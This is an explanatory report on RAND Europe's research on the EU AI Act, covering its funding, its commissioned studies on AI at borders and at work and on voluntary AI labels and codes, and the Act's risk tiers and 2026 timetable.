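# RAND Europe's research on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

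## RAND Europe, its sponsors and the law it studies

RAND Europe, the European arm of the US research institute RAND, is a non-profit policy research organisation with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. Since 2019 it has worked on several AI projects relevant to European regulation, particularly the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. The projects cover AI at borders and at work, voluntary labels and codes of conduct, the rules for the most capable AI models, and Europe's supply of computing power. Some had a public client, one was sponsored by a technology company, and others had no client, which affects how far each can be relied on.

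### Organisation, money and review

RAND Europe began in 1992 at Delft University of Technology as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis, and took its present name in 1997. According to a history by its president, Hans Pung, it consolidated its operations in Cambridge in 2006 and opened a Brussels office in 2008 to serve clients in the EU institutions. After the Brexit vote of 2016, it turned that office into a non-profit international association so it could keep working for clients inside the EU.

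Today RAND Europe consists of a British community interest company, the Belgian association and a Dutch foundation. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 list the British company among the subsidiaries that RAND owns or controls, and the British company controls the other two. A study from the Brussels office therefore comes from an EU legal body controlled by a British company with an American parent.

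*How We're Funded*, published by RAND Europe's parent, RAND, reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025, net of subcontracts and of research that RAND started itself. About 71% of this came from US federal agencies, about 13% from contributions, 2.5% from government agencies outside the US and international NGOs, and less than 1% from private companies. The breakdown has no separate line for RAND Europe, so it reveals little about who pays for the work done in Brussels or Cambridge.

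RAND also names every client whose active projects that year came to at least $100,000. These clients include four departments of the European Commission (defence industry and space, employment, migration and home affairs, and research and innovation) and Microsoft's Dutch company. The donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a charitable trust that gave on the recommendation of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Both Tallinn and Coefficient Giving have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND does not match the names to projects, so the list does not show whether any of this money went to the research on European law.

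Quality review follows rules that RAND sets for the whole institute. The 2022 revision of RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* sets out six broad commitments, with guidance on applying them when a project starts, while it runs and when its product goes to reviewers. RAND's *Research Integrity* adds a pledge to avoid real and apparent financial conflicts of interest. RAND Europe also holds an ISO 9001 certificate for quality management, which concerns how an organisation runs its projects. Most of this information is RAND's own description of its procedures, and neither that description nor the certificate can show that a particular finding is right.

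### The works and their standing

Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, commissioned RAND Europe to study AI in border management, and the European Parliament commissioned a study of AI and working conditions. Commissioned studies reach people who have some say over the rules or how they are used, but nobody, including the client, has to follow their findings.

Microsoft sponsored the third commissioned study, which covered labels, codes of conduct and other voluntary schemes for AI. RAND Europe states that it had full editorial control and that the report was peer reviewed under RAND's standards. These safeguards give some protection against a sponsor interfering with findings it dislikes, but less against its influence on the choice of question. Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in this question because the AI Act was still a draft and it was unclear how far voluntary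 schemes might take the place of binding rules.

When the Commission prepares a law, it can publish a call for evidence, and any person or organisation may reply on their own initiative. *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) answers a call of 9 April 2025 about a planned law on computing infrastructure, which is separate from the AI Act. RAND published the reply in its series of staff testimony to legislatures and official commissions. The reply gives the Commission direct strategic advice, but it has the same formal standing as any other submission.

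RAND also produced a set of briefing papers on the AI Act on its own initiative. insideHPC's *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024), a news item on the August 2024 launch, notes that researchers in Europe and North America wrote them. RAND's *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024), which introduces the set, lists contributors from RAND Europe, RAND in the US and the University of Michigan Law School. They wrote mainly for the staff of US legislators, worked from a rapid review of recent literature, and offered options for the US rather than firm recommendations. The papers are an introduction for American readers, not advice to the EU, and the contributors do not present them as comprehensive.

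| Date | Work | Sponsor | Question and method | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI in border management | Frontex | What AI could do for border and coast guards, and what stands in the way | Commissioned study |
| 2021 | AI and working conditions | European Parliament | How AI could change conditions at work | Commissioned study |
| 2022 | Labels, codes of conduct and other voluntary schemes | Microsoft | Which schemes exist and what helps or hinders them; literature review, crowdsourcing exercise with experts, interviews | Commissioned study |
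| 2022 | Roundtable on the same schemes | Microsoft, as a follow-up to the study | How practical such tools are, given the draft AI Act; online discussion on 27 April 2022 among policymakers, researchers and industry | Summary of an event |
| 2024 | Briefing papers on the AI Act | RAND's own initiative | What US legislators could learn from the Act; rapid literature review | Self-initiated briefings |
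| 2025 | Response on the Cloud and AI Development Act | RAND's own initiative | How the EU should approach computing power for AI; draws on earlier RAND research and outside analysis | Consultation response |

### How the AI Act works

*The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter on the law's origins, traces how EU policy moved away from industry self-regulation, which relied on non-binding ethics codes, and towards binding rules. The resulting Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm that a use or a model could do. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems, meaning finished applications.

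The top tier covers practices that the Act prohibits, of which the Commission counts nine. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public spaces (with narrow exceptions). The ninth was added in 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

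High-risk systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. A system can fall into this class because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify by serving a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and the management of workers, exam scoring, credit scoring, or migration and border control. Much of what RAND Europe studied for Frontex and the Parliament is in areas where the Act now classifies some uses as high-risk.

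Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have their own duties.

The next tier down covers systems that carry only transparency duties. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, providers of image or text generators must mark the output as synthetic, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk. They face no such requirements, though the organisations behind them still have a general duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The Commission believes most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

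General-purpose AI models have separate rules because the four levels depend largely on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The Act requires providers of these models to prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. One indicator of this risk is the amount of computation used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

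The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model providers. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also gave it exclusive charge of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect business premises, demand access and impose fines. National supervisors remain responsible for systems provided by border management or law enforcement authorities.

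The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers may choose not to use these standards, but they must then show compliance without that presumption.

Codes of practice serve a related purpose for general-purpose models and for the labelling of AI-generated content. They are voluntary, and providers can use them to show that they meet duties the Act imposes regardless. The Commission must assess whether the codes are adequate, and it may replace an inadequate labelling code with common rules.

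A code of conduct has much less legal force than a code of practice, despite the similar name. It is a voluntary promise to follow certain principles or requirements, such as applying some of the high-risk requirements to a system that is not high-risk. The AI Office and the member states encourage such codes. RAND Europe's study for Microsoft examined codes of conduct and labels. It was published before the Act had any codes of practice, and its findings do not automatically apply to them.

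### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The law's dates have moved partly because standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law. Its recitals cite delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to begin. It postponed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendment into account.

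| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; EU governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; deadline for generators already on the market before August 2026 to mark synthetic output |
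| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

In December 2026, the AI Office can already act against a model provider, but the high-risk duties for AI in recruitment or border control are still a year away. Those duties will not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, certain obligations under the Act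 will no longer apply to machinery.

### RAND Europe among the EU's advisers

Other organisations have contributed more directly to the Act. The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote the support study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which accompanied the original proposal. For general-purpose models, the Commission relied on its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, which used its own pool of outside experts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, reported that the service had published six studies, with proposals on questions close to the day-to-day application of the law: how to calculate training compute, when a modified model counts as new and which thresholds could define systemic risk.

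The AI Office has also contracted out safety work to consortia led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and by the consultancy Technopolis. The Parliament has used several suppliers. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, written for its industry committee by Graux, Garstka and colleagues at Timelex and GNKS Consult, examines how the Act overlaps with other EU digital laws. The study concludes that each law is well targeted but that together they are complicated.

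The European Commission's procurement notice *Framework Contracts for the Impact Assessments, Evaluations, Foresight and Strategic Analysis* (2024) lists "Rand Europe (EU)" as one of fifteen members of a winning group that also includes Technopolis and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The contract is with the Commission's department for research and innovation and covers "foresight on demand" for science, technology and innovation policy. The notice does not mention the AI Act. The whole contract is valued at €20 million, and the notice gives no figure for RAND Europe's share. Because this is a framework agreement, under which the Commission can order individual pieces of work later, membership of the group does not prove that RAND Europe has carried out any particular study.

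There is no known Commission contract with RAND Europe on the AI Act itself. RAND's list of funders for fiscal 2025 does not include DG CONNECT, the Commission department that houses the AI Office. None of the projects that RAND Europe listed between August and November 2026 is about the Act, though they include a study of how global technology companies' business models affect working conditions in the EU, and work with the UK's AI Security Institute on critical infrastructure. These records are incomplete. The funder list leaves out clients below $100,000 and contracts that ended before fiscal 2025, and a subcontract under another firm's name might not appear in either record.

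## Studies for EU bodies on AI at borders and at work

RAND Europe finished its AI studies for Frontex and the European Parliament at least three years before the AI Act entered into force, so readers can compare its advice with what legislators later decided.

### AI for border and coast guards

Silfversten, Huxtable and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Capabilities for the European Border and Coast Guard*, looked for ways the EU's border agencies could get the most out of AI. Frontex commissioned the 167-page study in November 2019. The team delivered the final report on 11 September 2020, according to a request for documents quoted in a letter from Frontex (2021). Riehle, in *Study on AI-Based Capabilities for Border Security*, dates the report's publication to 26 March 2021, less than a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

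The study had four research questions: how border agencies already used AI, which new systems they might use, in which areas of their work, and what steps they would need to take. According to RAND's *How AI can support the European Border and Coast Guard*, the team began with case studies, drawing on interviews and documents, and with horizon scanning, a search for emerging technologies. It then held an expert workshop using RAND's STREAM method (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Method).

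Popper, Kalra and colleagues originally designed STREAM in *Expediting Future Technologies for Enhancing Transportation System Performance* (2013) to help transport agencies identify, assess, shape and adopt new technologies. In the National Academies Press edition, they trace the main barriers to causes outside the technology, such as how agencies allocate money, their internal hierarchies and conflicts between goals, so a STREAM assessment has to consider the organisation as well as the technology.

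The workshop for Frontex compared AI technologies by potential impact, meaning how much they would improve the work of border guards, and by feasibility, meaning how hard they would be to introduce. A system with large benefits is still a poor choice for an agency that lacks the data or staff to run it.

The study covered nine technology areas:

- automated border control
- maritime domain awareness (keeping track of activity at sea)
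- machine learning optimisation
- surveillance towers
- heterogeneous robotic systems (different kinds of robots working together)
- small drones
- predictive maintenance of equipment
- object recognition
- analysis of geospatial data

The experts thought that each of these would bring at least a moderate improvement and that none faced overwhelming barriers, though RAND calls this an initial assessment. The trade publication HSToday quotes a more cautious line from the report, that AI is "generally believed to bring at least an incremental improvement" to existing methods. Both statements describe what people expected of the technologies, not their measured performance at a border.

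After the workshop, the team drew up an adoption roadmap for each area. One area was automated border control, meaning gates that check a traveller's identity, for example by comparing the face with the passport photograph. As with the areas overall, the experts judged that these gates would bring at least a moderate improvement and face no overwhelming barrier. For the roadmap, the team set out the current and desired levels of capability and the steps needed to move between them. It drew on interviews with technology experts and border staff, internal workshops and desk research.

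Those steps have to address the barriers the study found. The technical barriers include biased algorithms, which might make a gate wrongly reject some groups of travellers more often than others, and weak cybersecurity, which might leave it open to attack. Agencies also face high costs, a shortage of skilled staff, users who know little about AI, and a market dominated by suppliers from outside the EU. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the legal and ethical barriers concern human rights and regulation, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

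Linda Slapakova, who co-wrote the study, noted in RAND's *How the EU Can Overcome Barriers to Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that developers and agencies often test border technologies in controlled settings, which leaves it unclear how well they would work in the field. This also limits the workshop's findings, because the experts were estimating the benefits of technologies with little field evidence.

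RAND Europe advised Frontex to address three gaps: differences in knowledge between the groups involved, shortcomings in organisation and expertise, and missing evidence. It also outlined five roles Frontex could play in developing AI for borders and suggested that the agency decide which to take on.

### AI and working conditions

The Parliament's study had a much smaller evidence base. Deshpande, Picken and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 English-language sources and interviewed five people for *Improving working conditions using Artificial Intelligence*, which they finished in June 2021 for the Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age (AIDA). The interviewees came from two EU agencies, the International Labour Organization, the European Trade Union Confederation and a German institute for occupational safety, but none came from an employers' organisation.

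The forecasts of job losses varied widely. Estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation included 14% and 9%, while McKinsey estimated that technology could fully replace only 5%. Respondents to a World Economic Forum survey expected machines to displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and 97 million new roles to emerge. Deshpande and colleagues concluded that AI was more likely to take over tasks within jobs than whole jobs. They expected countries that already used a lot of technology, such as the Nordic states, to fare better than Bulgaria or Romania.

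They also concluded that AI would hit low-skilled and low-paid work hardest, but this is one of their less secure findings. They acknowledge that much of the literature was about automation in general and that they could not always separate the effect of AI. One of their sources compared patents with descriptions of job tasks and found that AI, unlike earlier software and robots, is aimed at high-skilled tasks. All of the literature predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so these forecasts are a poor guide to the labour market of 2026.

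The evidence on working conditions was mixed too. AI can take over dangerous tasks, and IBM used an AI tool to find out why staff were underperforming and suggest training. In a 2017 trial, 3,500 of IBM's 80,000 European employees improved and kept their jobs. But Amazon's experimental recruitment tool marked down CVs that appeared to come from women, because it had learned from a workforce in which men held most technical jobs. A study of call centres found that managers tended to use monitoring data to confirm opinions they already held. Deshpande and colleagues found mostly conceptual arguments about psychological harm and few direct examples.

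Few member states had policies on AI and working conditions. The German and Polish strategies focused on economic competitiveness, and those of Austria, Portugal, Denmark and Estonia did not address the labour market. France was an exception. It planned research on how people and machines could work together, and training for people whose jobs were at high risk.

The study made four recommendations to the EU and its member states:

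- invest more in digital skills
- collect detailed evidence on how AI affects different countries, sectors, occupations and groups of workers
- update employment rules to deal with AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal
- examine how the GDPR protects workers from the risks of AI

The last of these is worded more strongly in some places than in others. The study's executive summary mentions only examining the GDPR's role, whereas RAND's web summary, *Improving working conditions using artificial intelligence*, recommends adapting the GDPR's provisions on automated processing. The study's main text supports the stronger version, suggesting that the Parliament and the Council could adapt those provisions to cover the surveillance of workers.

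### How the advice compares with the AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses referred to in Article 6(2), with employment in point 4 and migration, asylum and border control in point 7. The Act treats the two areas differently in several ways.

| | At work | At borders |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Annex III, point 4: recruitment; decisions on promotion, dismissal and working terms; allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance | Annex III, point 7: lie detectors and similar tools; assessing security, migration or health risks; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; detecting, recognising or identifying people |
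| Emotion recognition | Prohibited by Article 5(1)(f), except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk under Annex III, point 1, where other law permits it |
| EU register of high-risk systems | Public entries | Entries in a non-public section, under Article 49(4) |
| Special transition | None specific to employment | Article 111(1): until 31 December 2030 for AI in certain large EU databases |

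The employment uses listed in point 4 closely match the study's concern with hiring, promotion and dismissal. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which addresses some of the secrecy that Deshpande and colleagues described.

RAND Europe was supporting a policy that the Commission had already chosen, so this agreement is no sign that the study influenced the law. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had treated AI in recruitment as high-risk, and its proposal for the Act came out in April 2021, two months before RAND Europe finished. Deshpande and colleagues cite both documents and call the proposal "particularly valuable".

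The Act also does less than the study recommended. The study called for governments to review employment law itself, whereas the Act mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. Employers must inform workers about a high-risk system, but the Act does not oblige them to negotiate over it. Article 2(11) allows the EU and member states to adopt laws that protect workers better. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unchanged, so the Act does not carry out the study's suggestion on automated processing.

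The EU has gone further for platform workers, such as delivery drivers who get their work through an app. Deshpande and colleagues warned that people who lost their jobs to AI might move into this kind of insecure work. Directive (EU) 2024/2831 restricts automated monitoring and decision-making on such platforms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The debate over rules for other workers continues. MLex's *Tighter rules on workplace AI needed, European Parliament study says* (2025) reports that a newer study for the Parliament's employment committee found gaps in existing law, including the AI Act. On 17 December 2025, the Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for rules on algorithmic management. It wanted a ban on processing data about workers' emotional state and private conversations, and said recruitment should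 not depend on an algorithm's decision alone.

Whether the Act classifies one of the nine border technologies in the Frontex study as high-risk depends on how it is used. An ordinary automated gate is probably not high-risk, because point 7 excepts verifying travel documents and point 1 excepts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A gate that also checked each traveller's face against a watchlist probably would be high-risk, as would a drone that used AI to detect people crossing a border. Software that predicts when a patrol boat needs repair would not be.

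For systems that do count as high-risk, the Act matches much of RAND Europe's advice. Slapakova called for comprehensive risk assessments and warned of bias, and the Act gives providers duties on risk management (Article 9) and training data (Article 10) that address these points. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with suitable competence and training. Frontex received its report before the Commission proposed the Act, so the report could have influenced the proposal, but there is no evidence that it did. Concerns about bias and oversight were already common in EU policy.

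AI in the databases behind the EU's border checks has the AI Act's longest transition if it enters service before 2 August 2027 (Article 111(1)). These databases include the Visa Information System and ETIAS, the planned system for authorising travel by visitors who do not need a visa. In *Automating Authority*, a report published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) expect both to use algorithms to assess whether a traveller poses a security, migration or epidemic risk. Systems covered by the transition do not have to meet most of the safeguards for high-risk AI until 2030, but the Act's prohibitions still apply to them, so Jones and Lanneau go too far in calling it a total exemption until then.

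### Statewatch's criticism

Jones and Lanneau argue that AI will reinforce discrimination and violence in policing and border control, and that making algorithms less biased would not change this. They say they see these developments as largely negative, but much of their evidence comes from official documents, many obtained through access requests. As far as they know, some of the most invasive ideas they found, such as using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, are not in use.

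They are right that the Act does not protect affected people outside the EU, so a visa applicant abroad cannot use its right to an explanation of a decision, though data protection law may offer one. They also object that providers can decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. This criticism is weaker, because Article 6(3) allows this exemption but never for a system that profiles individuals, so it cannot cover the traveller profiling that worries them most.

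Jones and Lanneau name RAND Europe among the firms that carry out policy studies on AI and security. They write that such studies largely seem to give "a veneer of independence and impartiality" to proposals that officials have more or less settled. As evidence, they cite a report by the EU's auditors on the Commission's use of consultants and a 2014 article about a study of Schengen borders. They do not examine the Frontex study at that point, so their charge is unproven in RAND Europe's case.

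There are still reasons for caution. RAND Europe had worked for Frontex before, on a study of border security research commissioned in December 2016, and a supplier has some reason to keep a returning client satisfied. The roadmap interviews were with technology experts and border staff, who are more likely than migrants or their lawyers to see AI as useful. Frontex also refused full access to the contract terms and correspondence, citing commercial interests and intellectual property, according to Statewatch's *Research on AI-based capabilities for Frontex*. The agency did publish the final report, and released the interim one with personal data removed.

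The greater limitation is that Frontex asked how to "maximise the opportunity" of AI, which left out whether it should have more surveillance at all. All four research questions were about where and how to use AI, and the study classed human rights among the barriers to adoption. Such a study can assess whether a technology is useful, what it needs and what might go wrong, so it can address some of Statewatch's factual concerns, for example about bias or poor testing. But the finding that nine technologies are useful and feasible does not address objections to what they are used for.

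That objection matters in practice because Frontex has continued to test such technologies. Inkstick and three other outlets investigated a drone surveillance network in Bulgaria that was piloted under a Frontex contract and presented at a closed meeting in Warsaw in September 2025.

A commissioned study can include more on rights if the client asks for it. Biometric Update's *Frontex ignores rights impact in border biometrics forecast, paper claims* describes a legal critique of a different Frontex study from 2022 that left out the effects of biometric technology on fundamental rights. But Frontex's *Annual report on the research and innovation 2022* (2024) describes two joint studies, on high-altitude surveillance craft and key enabling technologies, that had the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as a partner and included rights assessments. A similar assessment would have made RAND Europe's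 study a better answer to Statewatch, but could not have settled the political dispute over how the EU controls its borders.

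## Voluntary labels, codes of conduct and standards

Most AI systems fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so their makers are largely free to decide how to show that a product is safe and fair. Some use a label, certificate or code of conduct. In 2022 Camilla d'Angelo, Isabel Flanagan and colleagues at RAND Europe completed a study for Microsoft on such schemes. It is a useful survey of the schemes that existed, but it provides much less evidence on whether they worked.

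### The study and its two families of schemes

The team held scoping interviews to narrow the subject before the literature review, crowdsourcing exercise and main interviews. The research covered many countries and sectors, and included schemes that were still proposals.

In the preface, RAND Europe thanks Microsoft's Belgian team for its support throughout the study and names two reviewers, both from RAND Europe. One was Erik Silfversten, lead author of the Frontex study. Internal reviewers can catch mistakes, but they are a weaker check than outside reviewers.

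Microsoft held a forum soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its account of the event, *How Europe is moving forward with AI standards*, quotes the company's standards manager, Jason Matusow, saying that AI regulation was necessary. He added that the rules should reflect how people develop and use the technology. Microsoft did not openly argue for voluntary schemes in place of law.

D'Angelo and colleagues sorted the schemes into two groups. The first covers labels, certificates, kite marks and seals, which an organisation earns by meeting stated criteria, generally after an audit. The second covers codes of conduct and codes of ethics, which set out principles or requirements for organisations that develop or buy AI.

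The *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023) from Adra-e, an EU-funded project on AI, data and robotics, describes the same two families in almost the same words. It adds that codes generally have no measurable criteria and no audit. A buyer can ask to see the assessment behind a certificate, but for most codes must rely on the firm's own claim that it complies.

Adra-e lists about 40 schemes. They include marks such as Malta's national AI certification framework and the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and statements of principle such as the ethics codes of BMW and Bosch.

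### From criteria to a mark

At the Microsoft forum, Salil Gunashekar, a co-author of the RAND Europe study, described one of the German labels, which was inspired by the EU's energy label for household appliances. It would show buyers a separate rating of an AI product for each of six values: transparency, privacy, accountability, justice, reliability and sustainability.

VDE, a German technology organisation, published the first version in April 2022. In his slides, VDE's Sebastian Hallensleben presents the label as a short standard datasheet that a supplier can attach to a product. He lists five characteristics, with fairness in place of justice, and does not mention sustainability.

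Like an energy label, a datasheet of this kind describes a product but is not necessarily a sign of approval. A product could score well on reliability and badly on privacy, and the buyer would have to decide which matters more. For a certificate, somebody must also decide that the product is good enough.

Germany's Fraunhofer Institute has worked on a scheme that combines certification with a quality mark and covers both technical reliability and responsible use. Maximilian Poretschkin, a data scientist at the institute, told the forum about an industrial customer that wanted an independent test of its AI quality control system. The system relied on another company's text recognition service, which his team found difficult to assess directly, so the decision to award a mark can depend on suppliers other than the applicant.

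Renewal is difficult too. Poretschkin pointed out that an AI system can behave differently when its surroundings change, even if it has stopped learning. An audit can therefore go out of date without anyone changing the product, so a serious scheme has to repeat its checks, and somebody has to pay for them. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for developers and managers, describes certification as usually complex, costly and slow, and warns that people may forge certificates.

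### What the schemes might achieve

D'Angelo and colleagues thought labels and codes could build trust in products that many people find opaque, improve relations between firms in the supply chain and strengthen human oversight. They also thought a certificate could give buyers a benchmark, which might become an industry-wide standard and help certified firms compete abroad.

RAND Europe says only that a scheme could do each of these things. That caution was right, because many of the schemes were not yet widely accepted, so there were few effects to measure.

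In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) later tested the claim about trust by interviewing 12 people and surveying 302 in Switzerland. Labels significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy, but that worries about a model's performance are harder to ease.

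The wider evidence is less clear. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work with AI in various fields, reports strong interest in labels. It also notes that one earlier study found an effect on trust while another did not.

Showing that labels reliably increase trust would not be enough to justify them, because a label that raises trust in a bad product does harm. These studies measure how people react to a label, not whether the labelled product is safer.

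The study's list of challenges is more persuasive than its list of benefits, partly because some of the problems were already visible. The cost of assessment is hardest on small firms, and a firm has little reason to pay if it expects few customers to care about a label. D'Angelo and colleagues also doubted whether schemes would be legitimate without transparent third-party audits. Criteria are hard to write because the technology changes quickly and because an AI system's effect depends on its goals and on the organisation that uses it, which checking the software alone can miss.

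They also warned that a large number of schemes could confuse companies and consumers and so reduce trust. Patrick Bezombes, who co-chaired the AI focus group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, had made a similar point about standards at the Microsoft forum. He expected tens or hundreds more and said "this could become a nightmare".

The study ends with six lessons:

- involve an independent and reputable organisation, for example to carry out audits
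- bring people from different disciplines and interest groups into the design
- find new methods of assessment that cost less and adapt more easily
- share experience and evaluate schemes over time
- coordinate schemes so that the market stays understandable
- combine different tools for different uses, without expecting one to suit all

These lessons are sensible, but they are mostly informed opinion about what should help. The call for evaluation implies that there was little evidence of results. Some of the lessons also conflict, since independent audits and broad consultation add to the costs that the new methods are supposed to cut.

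RAND Europe published the themes of the follow-up roundtable of 27 April 2022 to stimulate debate. The publication records what participants thought about such tools and the draft AI Act, and contains no new test of the schemes.

### Why the Commission chose binding rules

By then the Commission had already decided against relying on a label. Its impact assessment of April 2021 compared five main options.

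| Option | What the EU would do | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label by law | Only firms that chose to take part |
| 2 | Write separate rules for particular sectors or problems | Firms covered by each set of rules |
| 3 | Set binding requirements for high-risk uses in one law | Those who supply or use high-risk systems |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct to option 3 | As in option 3, with other firms free to follow a code |
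| 4 | Set binding requirements for all AI in one law | Everyone who supplies AI |

According to Adra-e, fourteen member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, wanted a lighter approach with more self-certification. The employers' federation BusinessEurope accepted binding requirements for high-risk AI and thought a voluntary label could be useful for other AI, which is close to option 3+.

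Option 1 was weak because supervisors could enforce the requirements only against firms that had volunteered, so the makers of the most dangerous systems could stay out. A label also works by influencing buyers, who are often not the people at risk. For example, an employer chooses recruitment software, but applicants suffer if it is biased.

Option 4 would have closed that gap but also burdened spam filters and other harmless products. The Commission chose option 3+ because it put binding duties where the expected harm was greatest and kept costs down elsewhere. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Small firms still face the problem of cost under binding rules, but their competitors have to pay as well.

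RAND Europe published its study after this decision, so the study cannot have influenced it. The two are compatible, though, because the Commission's decision makes most sense if D'Angelo and colleagues were right to worry about weak incentives.

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a paper on auditing under the proposed AI Act, argued that organisations would still want voluntary ethics audits to support claims that go beyond legal compliance. The final Act kept the codes of conduct from option 3+ in Article 95.

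OECD's *AI Labeling* (2025) describes an Austrian plan to label AI systems in the federal administration. Austria treats the plan as a voluntary code of conduct. The label would let people see immediately that they are dealing with AI, but it would not indicate the system's quality.

### Trust labels after 2022

The Adra-e review provides a partial check on the study's finding that few schemes had caught on. Fatemeh Ahmadi Zeleti of the University of Galway wrote it in late 2023, and the project prepared a public version in April 2025. The review's shortlist is more informative than its agreement with RAND Europe on how to classify schemes, which is weak evidence because the review takes its two categories from earlier literature.

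Ahmadi Zeleti looked for labels and certificates that worked across sectors and were already developed and in use. The search identified eleven schemes, but some hardly meet the last condition. They include a recommendation by Germany's Data Ethics Commission for a mandatory label, a British certificate of fairness whose criteria industry had yet to define, and a certification programme with "Beta" in its name. Probably fewer than eleven general-purpose trust marks were therefore in use, which supports RAND Europe's warning about take-up.

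Attempts to merge schemes were also slow. In *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), VDE announced that it and the French consortium Confiance.ai aimed to create a joint label by 2023. At the end of that year, Adra-e still listed the VDE label as covering only Germany.

Adra-e addressed the confusion by judging labels on how well they covered Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. The developer of a low-risk product could then use a label to show that it voluntarily met the same requirements. This would give competing schemes a common set of requirements and make voluntary labels depend on the binding law. In the second part of its report, Adra-e accordingly describes self-regulation as a complement to regulation rather than a replacement for it.

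### The wait for common standards

Harmonised standards were supposed to set out that common core in detail, including how a provider should measure and document a system's accuracy.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for this purpose, JTC 21. According to the European Commission, it started work on 1 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the Act. The international bodies ISO and IEC already had their own AI committee, and the engineers' association IEEE was also writing standards.

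In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC to write European standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the delay contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties in July 2026, five years after JTC 21 started.

The delay fits RAND Europe's warning that it is difficult to write criteria for a fast-changing technology, but it doesn't prove the point, because standards bodies need consensus among many countries and interests, which takes time in any field. The delay does show a drawback of the study's advice to coordinate schemes. A single agreed standard spares firms from choosing among dozens of labels, but they may have to wait years for it, and in this case part of the law was delayed too.

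### A voluntary code with a legal duty behind it

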